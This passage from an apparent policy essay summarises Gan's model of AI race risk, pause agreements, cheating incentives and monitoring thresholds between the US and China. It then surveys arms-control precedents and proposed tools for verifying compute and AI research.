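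The follower's pause adds so little because Gan assumes the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to make the other country's AI safe. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each country's AI development stays dangerous until that country finishes.

| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
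| **Both race** | 80% | 99% |
| **Leader alone pauses for 12 months** | 29% | 94% |
| **Both pause for 24 months** | 7% | 79% |

Most of the benefit of a lone pause therefore depends on what the winner can do about the loser's AI. If the winner can do nothing, the follower's own safety work matters a great deal. The 94% would fall to 62% if the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower instead adopted half of what the leader learned about safety. This supports sharing safety methods, although the follower in Gan's model is already going as fast as it can, so safer methods can't lead it to speed up.

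Some rules that make the leader safer may increase the total danger. In one of Gan's examples, the leader must do its research with older models, a rule that resembles the waiting period Amodei proposed. On the leader's side alone, the rule cuts the risk from 75% to 68%. With a follower racing, it raises the total risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most when models are most capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. This result also assumes that the danger ends when one country finishes. If the danger lasts until both finish, the rule lowers the total from 99% to 97%.

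The leader can also try to lengthen the catch-up time. Halving diffusion, for example through better security, raises it from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly the purpose of chip controls, raises it to 13.3. This doesn't show that security is the better investment, because the two halvings are not equally difficult. In the simpler version, a 10% cut in the follower's own research and a 10% cut in diffusion each add about 0.6 months.

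### The temptation to cheat

A pause that both countries observe can last longer than 12 months if neither secretly continues development. Gan describes the temptation to continue secretly with the following payoffs, listing the leader's first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These numbers come from valuing survival at 1 for each country and control of the most powerful AI at 4. The countries split the 4 equally unless one breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful secret breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. With these payoffs, the countries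 face a prisoner's dilemma if they can't monitor each other.

Inspectors can change that if they discover a breakout soon enough. Let m be the rate at which they would discover one, in findings per month, and let w be the response window, the number of months in which a discovery still comes in time. The chance of a timely discovery is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. So the cheat gets 1.0 if inspectors find the breakout in time and 3.2 if they don't. Cheating doesn't pay if

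3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383.

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, which gives inspectors a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time. That is enough to deter cheating because success would leave a cheater only 0.7 better off than cooperating, while discovery would leave it 1.5 worse off.

This might not reassure a government, since a rival that wanted control more than Gan assumes could still cheat, and would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

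Gan assumes that monitoring also reduces the agreement's value to each country by 27m. Before that reduction, the agreement is worth only 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. At that level, monitoring deters cheating only if the response window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.9 months. The sixfold increase would reduce the agreement's value to each country by 5.2, more than three times its advantage over a race.

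Even when the window is long enough, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat still does better by advancing.

### Why the window shrinks

The follower's catch-up time sets how long the leader has to respond to a breakout. It is 12 months at the start of the pause. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, even though they don't use them to build more capable AI, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster.

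| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and Gan calls this the agreement's clock. The gap between the two countries' models doesn't change over that time, so a government that watched only the models would miss the growing danger.

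In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, if monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.4 months is enough and the agreement can last through month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 10.9.

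The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's baseline numbers, such a pause would lose its support within two years unless the two governments found ways to delay that loss.

The two countries could make their agreement last longer by agreeing to match each other's safety research. In Gan's example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5, because matching makes cooperation safer and a country that cheated would lose that benefit. They could also limit the number of new chips. The window for cooperation shrinks in this model only because computing power grows, so a freeze on computing power would keep it from shrinking.

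Restraint cannot last as long between countries that are more evenly matched. If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. If the two are level in both progress and computing power, a country that cheats by advancing secretly takes the lead at once. An agreement between them could last until month 12.4 if only a 12-month lead would be decisive, but could never start if a six-month lead were enough. On this reasoning, American chip controls make an agreement easier to keep, and China's progress in making its own chips makes it harder. However, China may refuse to sign while the controls remain.

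The dates also depend on how dangerous a race is. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, half the 80% used in the rest of the model. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and an agreement becomes possible in month 6.1 but fails after month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the agreement reduces the risk so little that it fails almost immediately.

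A bigger uncertainty is whether a breakout would bring a lasting advantage. Gan points out that if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart and still finish first, in month 39.6. The time it takes a rival to overtake therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful, for example because a country could use it to attack.

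### Inspection and military secrets

Gan counts the money and other resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the money is usually trivial and that the main drawback of inspection is that it exposes military secrets. A country has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it isn't cheating, but not so much that the rival learns how to beat it. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than the country can safely allow, the two sides can't make a deal.

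Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to hide more weapons. Inspectors who checked either would have learned how to reach him at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide.

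Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships because spies could count them in the shipyards. They couldn't agree on limits for armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared inspections would show how far its weapons stocks had run down.

The treaty that removed intermediate-range missiles from the American and Soviet arsenals shows how better inspection methods can help. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them at home. The two sides settled on much narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

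Gan's estimate of how long restraint can last would be shorter if inspections exposed secrets. Suppose each country loses secrets worth a further 0.3 through inspection, whether or not anyone cheats. The most that either will spend on monitoring then falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the shortest workable window rises from 6.9 months to 8.6, and the agreement fails after about a year.

Katzke and Futerman accept that this problem probably rules out arms control for AI in general, because armies and businesses use much the same systems. But they think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to inspect. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and neither the army nor the economy would depend on the system before it was built. A country could also keep its training computers separate from those that run military AI. And if a race is as dangerous as they think, governments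 should be willing to give up some secrets to avoid it.

Katzke and Futerman's argument works better for a dedicated government project than for the companies that lead AI development today. OpenAI and Anthropic sell each advance on the way to more powerful AI, so an inspector can't easily distinguish a forbidden project from an ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that inspection would become harder if better algorithms allowed developers to use smaller data centres.

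### What inspectors could check in 2026

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concluded that governments could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some agreements would need major investment in equipment. Researchers have since worked on tools that do the same job as the missile sensor, checking one fact about a data centre while revealing as little else as possible.

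One approach taps the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record digital fingerprints of all data going in and out, so that auditors can later check what the owner claims to have done. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya estimates that such taps would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Tapping the much heavier traffic between the chips inside is harder.

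Another approach is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires far more data exchange than running a finished one, so a limit can block training while the data centre keeps serving customers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments on real AI chips in which such limits separated the two uses. Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, has made a prototype.

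Software could also do some of the inspecting. Lawfare points out that human inspectors remember whatever they see, while both sides can examine a program beforehand to make sure it reports only what they agreed to share. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the idea. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes tapping networks, repeating calculations on several independent machines, and wiping computer memory to prevent hidden work. The system is still a design, and no two governments have used anything like it to check each other.

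All these tools work only at sites inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden sites is the weakest part of any agreement. Tracking new chips is easier, because one Taiwanese company makes almost all the advanced ones and only three companies make the memory they need. But about 20.2 million chips already exist. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner and has located the data centres that house 15% of the total.

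Satellites can find large data centres more easily than small ones. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and none below. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government trying to hide a site might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

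At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ calculations in about ten months. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer calculations than that. A government with good algorithms and a well-hidden site could therefore train a powerful model within the 12-month window at the start of Gan's pause.

AI research is harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the new methods behind two leading models. No known technique could find every group of chips that small. Researchers need more computing power to check that an idea works in a large model, so inspectors have a better chance of detecting that stage.

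Scher lists 28 ways to check that countries obey limits on research, some of which aren't ready to use. Many rely on people. Only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can improve the most advanced AI, so inspectors could interview them, and governments could offer rewards and asylum to those who report secret projects. These methods will work less well as AI takes over the research, because an AI system is easy to copy and won't necessarily report its owner.

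Governments have made much less progress than researchers. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September still wasn't working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with their November understanding on military AI.

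Chinese and Western researchers are at least working together. Their jointly written paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), examines what the two countries could verify and what they can learn from earlier cooperation. But the engineers still don't know what an agreement would require them to check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one claim.
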